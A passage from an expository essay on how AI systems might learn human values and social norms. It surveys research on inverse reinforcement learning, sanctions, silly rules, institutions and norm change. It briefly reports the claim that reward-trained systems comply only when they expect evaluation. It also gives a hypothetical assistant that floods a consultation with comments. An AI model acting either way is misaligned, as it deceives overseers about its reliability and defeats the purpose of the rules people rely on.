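A learner can also start from groups that people already identify with. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos as more collectivist on average, so the team expected the Latino participants to help others more.

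The participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks deliver as many bowls of onion soup as they can in 60 seconds. One cook has onions close to the stove, while the other has to walk much further. The cook on the easier side can put onions on a bridge for the other, but loses time by doing so. Participants played the first and third rounds on the easier side and the second on the harder side. They didn't know that the other cook was always a computer program.

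In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward function for each group. The Latino group's function gave more reward for an onion on the bridge and for the other cook holding one. An agent with this function valued sharing more, relative to cooking, than an agent with the White group's function, and this difference persisted in six new kitchen layouts.

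The researchers also tested the reward functions on a different problem. At each of 100 steps, an agent with a fairly good income decides whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. Oliveira and colleagues transferred the learned rewards by hand, treating an onion the other cook has as a resource the other agent has. The agent with the Latino group's rewards donated more often. No human participants did this task, so we don't know whether the two groups would have differed in it. The researchers say that if people behaved differently from the agents, the agents would be culturally misaligned.

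According to the University of Washington (2025), Rajesh Rao, who co-wrote the study, thinks a company could use this approach to teach a model a culture's values before deploying it there. But the reported test statistic implies that group membership accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in sharing. The standard deviation among Latino participants was 0.28, almost three times the difference between the groups. An assistant that chose a reward function by a user's ethnicity would often be wrong about the user and would also stereotype them. A hierarchical model could start from the group average and then learn from the person.

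In the second round, the researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to a program that gave them onions and the other half to one that never did. In the third round, those who had received help roughly doubled their sharing, while the others shared about as much as before. The difference between Latino and White participants was no longer statistically significant. So one minute of being helped had an effect comparable to that of cultural background. This suggests that sharing was at least partly a conditional preference in Bicchieri's sense. That is a more basic problem, because a fixed reward for an onion on the bridge can't change with what people expect of others.

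Oliveira and colleagues cite a similar problem with carrying values from one setting to another. Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. The description changed which norm seemed to apply, but presumably not the men's values.

### From values to norms

The methods described so far infer people's priorities from their choices. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to calculate which rules would suit a community's priorities, and illustrates it with the European Values Study, a large survey.

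One method represents a norm as a condition together with an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. For each value, every action has two scores between −1 and 1, one for how praiseworthy it is to perform the action and one for how praiseworthy it is not to. An obligation promotes a value if, according to that value, performing the action is good and skipping it is bad. A permission promotes the value if performing the action is good, and a prohibition promotes it if performing the action is bad and skipping it is good. A decision-maker supplies the candidate norms, and a computer searches for the set that best serves the community's values. The set cannot contain conflicting norms or a norm that a broader one already covers.

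One of their examples concerns people who find garbage in their way. The candidates are to permit kicking it aside, to require people to clean up garbage that blocks their way, or to require them to clean up all the garbage they see. These norms either conflict or overlap, so the community can adopt only one. The scores below are invented, for a community that gives tidiness a weight of 0.6 and getting around quickly a weight of 0.4:

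| Norm | Effect on tidiness | Effect on speed | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit kicking | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.28 |
| Clean what is in the way | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.24 |
| Clean everything in sight | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.18 |

The moderate rule wins. With these scores, the strictest rule would win if the weight on tidiness were above 0.67, and permission to kick would win if that weight were below 0.36. Suppose half the community has a weight of 0.3 and the other half 0.8. Their average is 0.55, so the calculation selects the moderate rule, although neither half would rank it first. This may be a fair compromise, but the average alone doesn't show that the two halves disagree.

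The calculation also treats people's values as fixed, although people who live under a norm may internalize it. Suppose that living with permission to kick garbage moves the average weight on tidiness toward 0.3, the moderate rule moves it toward 0.6, and the strictest rule moves it toward 0.8. Each rule then produces the values that favor it. We can call each of these three pairings a value-norm equilibrium, because the community's values give it no reason to change the norm, and living under the norm maintains those values. A system that measured current values and recommended the best norm for them would endorse whichever equilibrium the community happened to reach. If the system also enforced its recommendation, it could cause value lock-in.

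The choice of a rule doesn't determine whether people would keep it. In Boyd and Richerson's model, a rule lasts only if the expected punishment for breaking it outweighs the burden of keeping it. A community may value tidiness but have nobody willing to scold a stranger for leaving a bottle on the path.

### When a group average describes no group

One could object that most of these methods are social statistics without a sociological model. A mean and a variance describe a population, but not who expects what of whom, or what happens to a person who doesn't meet those expectations.

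Suppose fathers in two offices behave as if time at home had an average weight of 0.2, with a variance of 0.1. In the first office, the men care more about their careers. In the second, the manager passes over men who take long leave, which lowers the apparent weight of time at home by 0.5 for everyone. The hierarchical model gives the same prior in both offices, and the same estimate of 0.32 for a father whose few choices suggest 0.8. That is a fair estimate of what he wants in the first office, but in the second it should be 0.82. If a new manager stopped punishing long leave, behavior would change only in the second office.

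The objection applies fully to the train travelers. The 88 people who cared most about time had probably never met, and had no expectations of one another. They are a group only because a computer sorted them together. The objection also applies to the kitchen experiment, where the researchers averaged the behavior of people who shared an ethnic identity but played separately, each with a program. Serramia and colleagues represent norms, but not the people who enforce them. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum come closest to a sociological model, because the children in their theory take on values from particular people, which at least partly explains how values spread.

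Still, nothing prevents a hierarchical model from including sanctions. The group level could contain an expected penalty $s$ for long leave as well as a mean for what people privately want:

$$\hat{w}_j \sim N(w_j - s, \sigma^2), \qquad w_j \sim N(\mu, \tau^2).$$

Choices made under a single set of sanctions would reveal only the difference $\mu - s$, as with the man and his wine. To separate the two terms, the learner would need to see the same men under another manager, or learn how the office treats those who stay away.

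## Learning norms from approval, punishment and institutions

An assistant that knew how the office treats men who take long leave could better estimate what those men privately want. It would also know what a newcomer has to do to get along there, which is useful in itself. Some researchers think an AI system should learn a community's norms before its members' values, or even instead of them. Sanctions are good evidence for a system with this aim. The students who publicly marked down a dissenting wine taster gave a false impression of what they thought of him, but watching them would have helped anyone who wanted to avoid trouble in that group.

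### Shared judgments instead of shared preferences

The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, criticizes the usual picture of alignment, in which designers extract people's preferences and build them into a machine. She thinks this misrepresents how people come to behave acceptably toward one another. In her view, members of a society coordinate on shared judgments about what is acceptable without all having the same preferences, and those judgments shape much of what they think and want.

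Gillian Hadfield's argument starts with the benefits of cooperation. If one person fetches water and another picks berries, each gets better at one job, but neither can risk specializing without being confident of a share of what the other brings back. The group therefore needs rules and a way to enforce them. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains how rules could hold even among people who care only about themselves. Enough members must be willing to punish conduct that didn't harm them, and they must punish the same conduct. Punishment here includes mockery, criticism and exclusion.

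Agreement about what to punish matters as much as willingness to punish. Suppose someone would gain 4 from an act, and each of his ten colleagues is willing to impose a loss of 1 on an offender. If each colleague punishes whatever they personally dislike, and only three dislike this act, he loses 3 and still gains overall, so he goes ahead. If all ten punish the acts on a shared list that includes this one, he loses 10, which is more than he gains.

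Hadfield and her co-authors call whatever produces the list a classification institution. In a small band of hunter-gatherers, it may be talk around the fire. As groups grow and their members have less in common, talk leaves more disputes unsettled, and people turn to elders, courts or legislatures. Hadfield counts everyday conversation as an institution too, such as a discussion of whether a coworker should have left the milk out. Legal philosophers have long admired rules that are clear, general, stable and impartial. In this theory, these qualities have a practical use, because people won't join in punishing unless they can predict what others will punish. A recognized institution can also change a rule without first changing what anyone wants, as legislatures did when they made seat belts compulsory.

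Hadfield concludes in the essay that AI systems need "normative competence", the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behavior provoked them, and adjust. She thinks that a person dropped into any human community could work out how to behave there, and that a list of norms is no substitute for this ability. Her example is an image generator that has learned a rule against drawing only white men and applies it to German soldiers in 1943. A human illustrator would have known not to apply the rule there, or would have asked what the picture was for.

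This is a persuasive account of how people with different preferences can live together, but it doesn't show that a machine can do without knowing those preferences. Norms usually leave many options open. If the office comes to accept any leave of up to five months, an assistant that knows this still doesn't know how long a particular father wants to stay at home. A more plausible approach is for a system to learn norms first, to find out which options are acceptable, and then use what it knows of a person's values to choose among them. The essay also acknowledges a gap in the theory, which is that nobody has established why people bother to punish. It adds to the motives in the evolutionary models by suggesting that people may punish to show that they still support the group's rules.

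### What silly rules tell the members of a group

Any learner that studies sanctions will find people enforcing rules that appear to have no practical benefit. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule silly if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. Their example comes from ethnographers who lived with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part over a fire, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips but used only nine of the arrows, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun.

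A machine that used inverse reinforcement learning to learn how to make a good arrow might well leave the feathers unsmoked and use whatever colors were at hand. The ethnographers met one man who used brightly colored feathers and made his arrows much longer than usual. The others mocked him, and he was the only man who didn't socialize with the rest of the village. The rule against bright feathers makes sense to the Awá because they associate such feathers with spirits and ancestors.

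Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can keep a useless rule in place. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a group may benefit from having some useless rules. In their model, two members of a group, a potential victim and a bystander, meet an outsider who may break a rule. Some members always punish violations and others never do, and the outsider follows the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider follows it and loses 1 when he breaks it. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses anything. Punishers lose a small amount in every encounter to signal that they are punishers. Members don't know how many punishers the group contains, and can leave at any time for a payoff of zero.

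If we ignore the signaling cost, membership is worthwhile when more than half of the members are punishers. Suppose that 60 percent are, and that a member begins with the correct estimate but very little confidence in it, as if she had seen only two people. Without silly rules, there is a 40 percent chance that the first bystander she encounters doesn't punish, which would lower her estimate to 40 percent. If there are nine silly encounters for each important one, she will see about ten bystanders in the same period, and the chance that her estimate is then below one half is only about 17 percent. She learns whether people around her enforce rules from silly encounters in which nothing else is at stake.

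Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. When members had this little confidence and lost little by signaling, about three-quarters of the groups in which nine of every ten encounters were silly survived for 250 periods, with an average of 50 members left. The groups with fewer silly rules that survived lost most of their members. When the researchers reduced the share of punishers to 40 percent, which made leaving the better choice for members, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

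Silly rules were a burden with no benefit when members already knew how many punishers there were. If 60 percent are punishers and a member is the victim half the time, she gains an average of 0.1 from each important encounter. If each signal lowers a punisher's payoff by 0.02, the ten signals that go with that encounter lower it by 0.2, twice the average gain. With that loss per signal, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly in the simulations.

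The result depends on the assumption that a punisher enforces every rule. A reaction to the wrong feathers is evidence of how people would react to a theft only if that assumption holds. In an office where colleagues tease a man about his tie but do nothing when a manager bullies someone, a newcomer who relied on the teasing would wrongly expect them to object to the bullying.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that a machine which doesn't distinguish silly rules from important ones will make two mistakes. It will expect all rules to vary equally between places, although speed limits, unlike dress codes, usually can't differ without a reason. It will also treat every rule it sees people enforce as equally important, which does no harm until it can't follow them all. For example, if a hospital assistant has to skip some rules during an evacuation, it should stop using surgeons' titles before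 it stops checking patients' identities.

### Learning to enforce a taboo

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020; revised journal version 2022), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, asked whether silly rules could also help agents that have to learn from scratch how to comply and how to punish. Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, collected berries of 24 colors. One color was poisonous, but only after 100 steps did the poison start to reduce what the agent gained from every berry. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to learn which color was poisonous.

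In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed color in the eyes of the others, who could then earn points by hitting it with a beam. In other populations, a second and harmless berry was taboo as well. The payoffs were:

| Event | Points for the agent | Points for its target |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a berry | 4 (1 after the poison takes effect) | – |
| Punishing an agent that broke a taboo | 15 | −35 |
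| Punishing any other agent | −20 | −35 |

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one taboo they did, because punishment came soon after they ate the berry. Populations with two taboos broke them more often at first, but later ate fewer forbidden berries in total than populations with one, and suffered less from poison. Some populations with one taboo also went back to punishing agents that had done nothing wrong, but none with two taboos did.

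Köster and colleagues suggest that the harmless berry gave the agents more practice at punishing. An agent had to notice the changed color, approach and aim, and a harmless taboo gave as much opportunity to learn this as a useful one. The group's total rewards were clearly higher with two taboos only in the third and fourth tenths of training. The advantage probably didn't last because of the burden of enforcing a useless rule. The study doesn't explain where taboos come from, because the researchers supplied the rules, the marks and the reward for punishing. They compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the law and left enforcement to private individuals.

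The experiment reveals a problem with telling a machine to prioritize important rules. The two taboos looked the same to the agents, and they would look the same to a learner that studied only the punishments. Asking people may not help either. Köster and colleagues mention groups in Latin America who add a handful of ash to the pot when cooking maize. Most can say only that it is their tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can be fatal. An assistant that classified the ash as a silly rule and left it out to save time could do serious harm. To distinguish important rules from silly ones, it would need to know what happens to people who break them, aside from punishment.

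### Learning the rules from public sanctions

Köster's agents didn't have to learn what was forbidden, but the agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) do. Vinitsky and colleagues had in mind settings such as traffic, where rival companies won't share their cars' goals or software but anyone can hear a horn. Every agent sees every sanction, including those that involve only others, much as people learn of sanctions through gossip.

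Each agent trains a classifier, a program that looks at a situation and estimates the probability $\Psi$ that the group would punish what another agent is doing. The agent then receives an extra reward for agreeing with the group whenever it punishes someone:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it punishes and } \Psi \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it punishes and } \Psi < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not punish.} \end{cases}$$

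In most of the experiments, the penalty for punishing the wrong agent ($\beta$) was twice the reward for punishing the right one ($\alpha$). The agents received no such reward for complying, but they learned to comply because a hit from the beam froze them for 25 steps, and they lost 10 points if a second hit came soon afterward.

In one of the two games, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each color grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone gains if they all plant the same one. But half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colors, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. Agents take on the color they last planted and turn gray when they eat, so other agents can recognize free riders.

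The extra reward turns small chance differences in punishment into norms. Suppose that agents, playing almost at random at first, hit red planters in 6 percent of encounters and blue planters in 4 percent, and that red and blue planters are equally common. The training gives punished and unpunished encounters equal total weight, so the classifier will estimate the probability of punishment at about 0.55 for red planters and 0.44 for blue ones. From then on, every agent gains reward by hitting red planters and loses reward by hitting blue ones, and the difference grows.

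Over 20 runs, the leading color covered more than half of the field on average, and agents with the classifier earned more than similar agents without it, even after subtracting the penalties for being hit. Both groups punished about as often, so the punishment by agents with the classifier must have been more effective. In the second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, the improvement was similar over ten runs.

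But many of the groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. Switching the whole field to red would have doubled the value of a berry for eight agents and, once the new plants had grown, left the other eight no worse off. A learner that inferred preferences from such a field would conclude the agents liked blue berries. One that inferred only the norm would identify it correctly and plant blue, but would have no reason to suggest another color.

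Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop the classifier from learning after a fixed period. When they let it continue in the pollution game, the group's rewards rose early and then fell quickly. They couldn't establish why, but a well-enforced norm may leave no violations to learn from, causing the classifier to forget it. A newcomer to a human community faces the same problem, and could live in a peaceful village for years without seeing anyone punished for murder. Freezing the classifier avoids the forgetting, but it also prevents the agent from learning about later changes in what the group punishes.

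Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but not as well as those that saw every sanction. All the agents knew which events were sanctions, which is another advantage that real newcomers lack. People often show disapproval by silence or by keeping their distance. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* reports that metanorms, the informal rules about how to respond to a violation, vary substantially between societies. A learner may therefore have to work out how people in a society show disapproval before it can learn what they disapprove of.

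Later work with language models suggests that this is hard. In 2025 Hadfield said that her group was testing whether newcomers would do better with a "normative module", a component that gives extra weight to what others punish. This became the extra component in Wynn and colleagues' experiments. It helped newcomers follow the hidden norm but didn't stop them from copying the others' personal habits. Versions that concentrated on sanctions copied fewer habits, which partly supports Hadfield's view, but they still couldn't isolate the rule. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the component's written rule also required a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". Wynn and colleagues suspect that these components pick up patterns that the underlying model already produces easily, whether or not anybody enforces them.

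### Appropriateness, roles and reasons

Joel Leibo, who worked on both berry experiments, later developed a broader theory with Alexander Vezhnevets and other colleagues. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) holds that people usually decide what to do by asking, in effect, what someone like them does in such a situation. They answer by completing a familiar pattern, much as a language model continues a text, and usually without weighing rewards. What counts as appropriate depends on the context, is often arbitrary, and persists because people encourage some conduct and discourage other conduct. The same applies to machines, so a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant would be out of place from one that handles customer complaints. A 2026 version of the theory extends it to norms of rationality.

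On this account, the father may go back to work after two weeks because that is what men in his office do, without comparing the two leaves. A learner that explained his choice by a private value for each option would then be estimating values he doesn't have. The account describes many habits well, but two men in the same office can still act differently. The theory can explain this by saying that they see themselves as different kinds of person. Whatever makes one of them "a man who puts his children first" then explains much of what other theories explain by values, and a learner would have to infer it.

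Tan Zhi-Xuan, who also worked on the cafeteria and orchard models, proposes a different target for alignment in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize what they call preferentism, the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values and that a machine should satisfy them. They argue that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. For example, an assistant that advises employees about leave should tell the father about all five months, whatever his manager prefers and even if the father himself would rather hear that the limit is two weeks.

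This sensibly avoids adding up everyone's preferences about everything. But preferences still affect how people negotiate, because the father and his manager will each favor standards that give them what they want. A standard that both accept may also reflect how easily the manager could replace the father.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to align AI systems and the institutions around them concurrently with what people value. They object that preferences, as economists and AI researchers usually model them, "contain no information about their origin, justification, or social meaning". Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in such a model whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. When two groups disagree about free speech, the model records that they rank it differently but not the reasons they might give each other.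 It also represents a society's rejection of slavery as just another change of taste.

The objection is right about bare rankings. It is less convincing about everything a utility function could contain, because Krupka and Weber's formula has a separate term for what the group considers appropriate. But the formula still turns the norm into one more number in an individual's private calculation. If a father's utility for long leave is 0.5 lower because his manager punishes it, the number predicts his choice as long as the manager stays. It doesn't capture that he might reasonably resent the penalty, or that he and his colleagues could together get it removed.

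Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which would record why people hold a value and how it relates to other values and to shared norms. An assistant with such a model might infer that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, and has no interest in living as long as possible. The researchers admit that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. To separate values from addictions, fads and other influences on choice, they want models to pick out what most people would recognize as a legitimate value. This test could exclude the values of unpopular minorities, which most people have often failed to recognize.

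### Conformity and unjust norms

A machine that learns from disapproval will tend to learn the norms of whoever expresses it most. A firm might have ten managers who each object to long leave about four times a year, and 90 employees who support it but each say so only once in three years. A learner would observe 40 objections and 30 expressions of support a year, so 57 percent of the reactions would be hostile even though 90 percent of the people are in favor. The learner might correctly predict which behavior will cause trouble, but it would be badly wrong about what the firm's members think the rule ought to be.

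A learner that acts on a norm it has learned can help keep that norm in force. If the assistants in this firm all advise new fathers to return early, correctly predicting that they will otherwise hear remarks, fewer men will take the long leave. Colleagues will then have less chance to get used to it, and the remarks will continue. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their agents might arrive only at harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this an advantage for modeling real societies, where such norms are common, but it is hardly an advantage in an assistant.

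The norms may also be out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses researchers who used children's stories to teach artificial agents how people normally behave. Stories from even ten or twenty years ago can reflect ideas about parenting that have since gone out of fashion, and robots that learned from them might perpetuate those ideas. A system that learns from current sanctions has less of this problem, as long as its classifier is still being updated.

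Hadfield's emphasis on institutions partly answers these worries. If a system follows the rulings of a legislature or court that people can influence, its conduct will change when the rules do. But citizens often have to break a norm, or at least argue against it, before an institution will reconsider it. A system that only complies with norms may be safe enough, but one that also helps punish violations, as Hadfield and colleagues would like, could make it much harder for anyone to be the first to object.

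Compliance that depends on sanctions may also be unreliable. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that rewarding a system for how its behavior scores tends to make it comply only when it expects to be evaluated. Similarly, the man with the wine abstains mainly when his neighbors can see him. The berry game couldn't reveal this problem because an agent's color showed what it had last planted. *Norms at a Price* recommends designing systems so that clearly impermissible actions are unavailable to them, and using training and oversight for cases where a rule needs interpretation. That seems sensible for a machine that handles payments, where designers can block a transfer, but it is much harder for one that mostly gives advice.

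### The letter of a norm and its purpose

People can often follow a rule while defeating its purpose. Suppose a town invites comments on a building plan and promises to answer each one. The arrangement works because writing a comment takes a resident an hour or so, and few bother. An AI assistant that submitted ten thousand different comments for its client would break no rule, but the town would have to abandon either the promise or the consultation. Many norms similarly depend on human limits that nobody thought to write down.

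Critics of norm learning conclude that a machine has to follow the spirit of a norm, and that this takes much the same knowledge as learning human values. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) offers a way to follow the spirit of a norm. It treats rules as stored results of agreements that people have made, or would make if they had time to bargain. A sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles saves everyone from negotiating, but it may serve no purpose once the emergency is over. When a rule seems to misfire, a system can consider what the people affected would agree to. That depends on their interests and values, so the system can't ignore these, as the critics argue.

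However, the assistant needs to know much less about people's values than a complete value learner would. To see what is wrong with the ten thousand comments, it has to understand that the town wants to hear from its residents and has a small staff. It doesn't have to know how each resident weighs family against work. The objection shows that norm learning requires some knowledge of people's values, but not that designers must solve value learning first.

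Letting a system consider the purpose behind rules has its own dangers. A driver who is late for work will easily persuade himself that the emergency is over, and a machine serving an impatient client might do the same. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes this tension between rules and judgment in Anthropic's constitution for its models. Clear rules are predictable and easy to check, but following them rigidly can lead to bad results. Judgment can adapt to new situations, and the paper describes it as more robust, in principle, when circumstances change. Judgment is also harder to check, so it is probably best suited to cases where a mistake would do little harm or the system could ask a person first.

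Hadfield thinks that communities need institutions because rules are ambiguous. A phrase like "due process" means little without courts to decide what it requires, and she doubts that a written constitution can guide a machine without something similar. According to *Alignment is social*, ICML's abstract of the same talk, she proposes training models to justify their behavior in debate and having juries of people oversee what models do. A jury could settle whether ten thousand comments are an abuse of the consultation, but it could hear very few such cases, and assistants make small decisions like this all day. An assistant would usually have to predict the verdict, which would require knowing what the jurors wanted the rule to protect.

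## Predicting how norms change

An assistant that has learned what a group expects of its members will give bad advice if those expectations change and it doesn't detect the change. Learning what each person wants and adding up the results can fail to predict such changes, because two groups whose members want almost the same things can behave very differently.

### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) models how people decide whether to join a collective action, such as a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must join before the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. An "instigator" has a threshold of zero and will riot alone, while a respectable citizen with a lot to lose from an arrest might have a threshold of 80 or 90 percent.

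Suppose a crowd of 100 people contains one person with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts to riot. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still riot, but nobody else would join. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51. An observer who inferred preferences directly from behavior would think that the first crowd was full of rioters and the second had only one, although 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both.

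A learner that knew every threshold exactly could predict both outcomes. But thresholds are hard to measure, and a small error about one person could make the prediction wrong by 99 people. The learner would also need to know who can see whom, which strongly affected the spread of the unpopular norm in Centola and colleagues' simulation.

Real people don't follow their thresholds so exactly, and this may make groups more predictable. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups. For example, suppose each of the 99 bystanders in the second crowd has a 1 percent chance per minute of joining at random. The chance that at least one joins in a given minute is then 63 percent. Once one does, there are two rioters, which is enough to bring in both people with a threshold of 2, and the riot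 then spreads to everyone. If people join at random less often, the riot will probably still happen eventually, but it is hard to predict when.

### When nobody wants to go first

Norms that people keep only for fear of disapproval can collapse in the same way. Suppose that drinking at a public dinner is worth $b$ to the man with the wine, and that he expects disapproval worth 3 if everyone else abstains. If the disapproval shrinks in proportion to the share $x$ of people who already drink openly, he will drink when

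$$b > 3(1-x), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad x > 1 - \frac{b}{3}.$$

For him, $b$ is 1, so his threshold is 67 percent. If everyone in the community has the same preference, nobody drinks in public, although they would all like to. Their private preferences can change a lot without any visible effect. If $b$ had risen from 0.5 to 1 for everyone over ten years, their thresholds would have fallen from 83 to 67 percent, but a learner that watched public dinners would have seen no change.

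If $b$ instead varies evenly from 0 to 3, the thresholds vary evenly from 0 to 100 percent, as in the first crowd. One person who drinks openly could then start a cascade, without anybody's taste for wine changing. Kuran explained the revolutions of 1989 in much this way. After years of preference falsification, he argued, a fairly small event could bring large numbers of people into the streets.

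### The end of footbinding

Footbinding in China lasted about a thousand years and ended in a single generation, according to UC San Diego's *It takes a village or 10*. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), by the political scientist Gerry Mackie, explains why it lasted and why it ended so quickly by treating it as a self-enforcing convention. Parents bound their daughters' feet because other families required it of a bride. A family that stopped on its own would have left its daughter without a husband, and other families would have kept the same requirement.

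Mackie also described "belief traps", which are beliefs that people find too risky to test. Parents who thought that no man would marry a woman with unbound feet could test this only by risking their own daughter's future.

An invented example shows why the practice could end so quickly. Suppose 100 families marry among themselves. Each would gain 2 by not binding its daughter's feet but would lose 10 if she couldn't marry, and a daughter needs about 20 families willing to accept her. A family that stops alone is worse off by 8. If 20 families stop together and accept one another's daughters, each is better off by 2. In Granovetter's terms, every family has a threshold of 19 others, so there are no instigators, and the practice continues even though every family would prefer to end it.

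Chinese reformers formed associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons was essential because it supplied husbands for daughters whose feet were not bound. Reformers also ran education campaigns and used foreign disapproval. The pledge could work without changing how much any family cared about its daughter's health or marriage, because it changed what each family could expect of the others.

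Mackie recommended the same approach for ending female genital cutting in Africa. In 1998 he learned that villagers in Senegal had independently invented the pledge, that it had succeeded in Malicounda, and that nearby villages were making pledges of their own. Since these reformers didn't know his theory, their success is better evidence for it than the success of a program he had designed would be. But later reviews of campaigns against cutting described progress overall as slow, and few researchers have tested the theory systematically. The Chinese case is also hard to interpret, because the pledges, the education and the foreign criticism all came at the same time.

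Mackie writes that parents who have their daughters' genitals cut "do it because they love their daughters". An AI system that correctly inferred this motive might still advise each family to continue, since no family can safely stop alone. To give better advice, it would have to account for the possibility of families stopping together.

### Arguments that persuade both sides

Threshold models explain how a norm can change quickly, but they don't predict which norms will change or in what direction. Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and their colleagues have tried to predict this with moral argument theory. They distinguish "individualizing" arguments, which appeal to harm, fairness or liberty and persuade people of most political views, from "binding" arguments, which appeal to loyalty, authority or purity and mainly persuade moral conservatives. According to the theory, opinion moves toward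 the position with the "argument advantage", meaning better support from individualizing arguments. For example, people usually defend gay marriage by appealing to fairness and liberty and oppose it by appealing to purity and authority, so the theory predicts growing acceptance.

*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple model of how moral norms change. A share $q$ of the population are moral liberals and the rest are conservatives. At each step, a person has a probability $d$ of hearing an argument for somebody else's opinion. If the two disagree, the argument changes the listener's mind with probability $s$. This probability falls to $(1-a)s$ for liberals who already hold the position with the argument advantage, where $a$ is the size of the advantage.

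Suppose that half of each group holds the advantaged position, that $ds = 0.1$ and that $a = 0.4$. In the first step, 2.5 percent of liberals adopt the position and 1.5 percent abandon it, so their support rises by one percentage point. Among conservatives, 2.5 percent move in each direction, so nothing changes. But conservatives will now hear slightly more arguments for the position, because more liberals hold it. Their support changes by

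$$c_{t+1} - c_t = d\,s\,q\,(l_t - c_t),$$

where $l_t$ and $c_t$ are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the position. If the population is half liberal, conservative support rises by 0.05 points in the next step, and it continues to follow liberal support upward. Conservatives find both sides' arguments equally persuasive throughout. Their opinions change because of what they hear from others, so someone who studied only how conservatives respond to arguments would not have predicted it.

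The researchers measure the argument advantage by asking people which arguments someone could use for each side of an issue, then comparing how well the individualizing arguments fit the two sides. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) used these ratings in a preregistered test to forecast American opinion on 102 issues. The next round of the General Social Survey, in 2021, covered 60 of them. The table compares these forecasts with a forecast that continued past trends and one that assumed no change. Errors are averages of the squared difference in percentage points.

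| Forecast | Error, all 60 issues | Direction correct | Error, 46 issues | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument advantage | 29.7 | 68% | 15.7 | 76% |
| Past trends | 29.7 | 60% | 18.3 | 61% |
| No change | 32.7 | – | 21.3 | – |

The forecast did better than assuming no change, which was the criterion the researchers had set in advance, but the improvement was small. The forecast's squared error of 29.7 corresponds to a typical miss of about 5.4 points, compared with 5.7 for assuming no change.

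The largest errors were on issues connected with the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol, such as police violence and free speech for people who advocate military rule. The results for 46 issues, which exclude these, are more impressive, but the researchers decided on this comparison after seeing the data. The survey also had to replace interviews with an online questionnaire because of the pandemic, and the response rate fell from 60 to 17 percent, so some of the apparent changes in opinion may come from changes in who answered.

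The theory does better over longer periods. When Strimling and colleagues used opinion data up to 2010 to predict opinion in 2018, the squared error was 19.9, compared with 27.8 for a prediction based on past trends and 44.9 for one that assumed no change. But they already knew the 2018 results, and the argument ratings came from surveys done years after 2010, so this was not a true forecast. People may find it easier to think of fairness arguments for a position once it has become popular.

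The 2025 study has the same weakness but covers many more countries. It compared argument ratings from 965 people in the United States and Greece with changes in opinion on 33 issues in 94 societies. The correlation was 0.63, so the ratings accounted for about 40 percent of the variation between issues in how much opinion changed. Acceptance of homosexuality had one of the largest argument advantages and changed fastest. The odds of accepting it rose by a factor of 1.9 per decade, which would, for example, take acceptance from 30 to 45 percent in ten years. Opinion also moved faster in societies that relied more on individualizing arguments.

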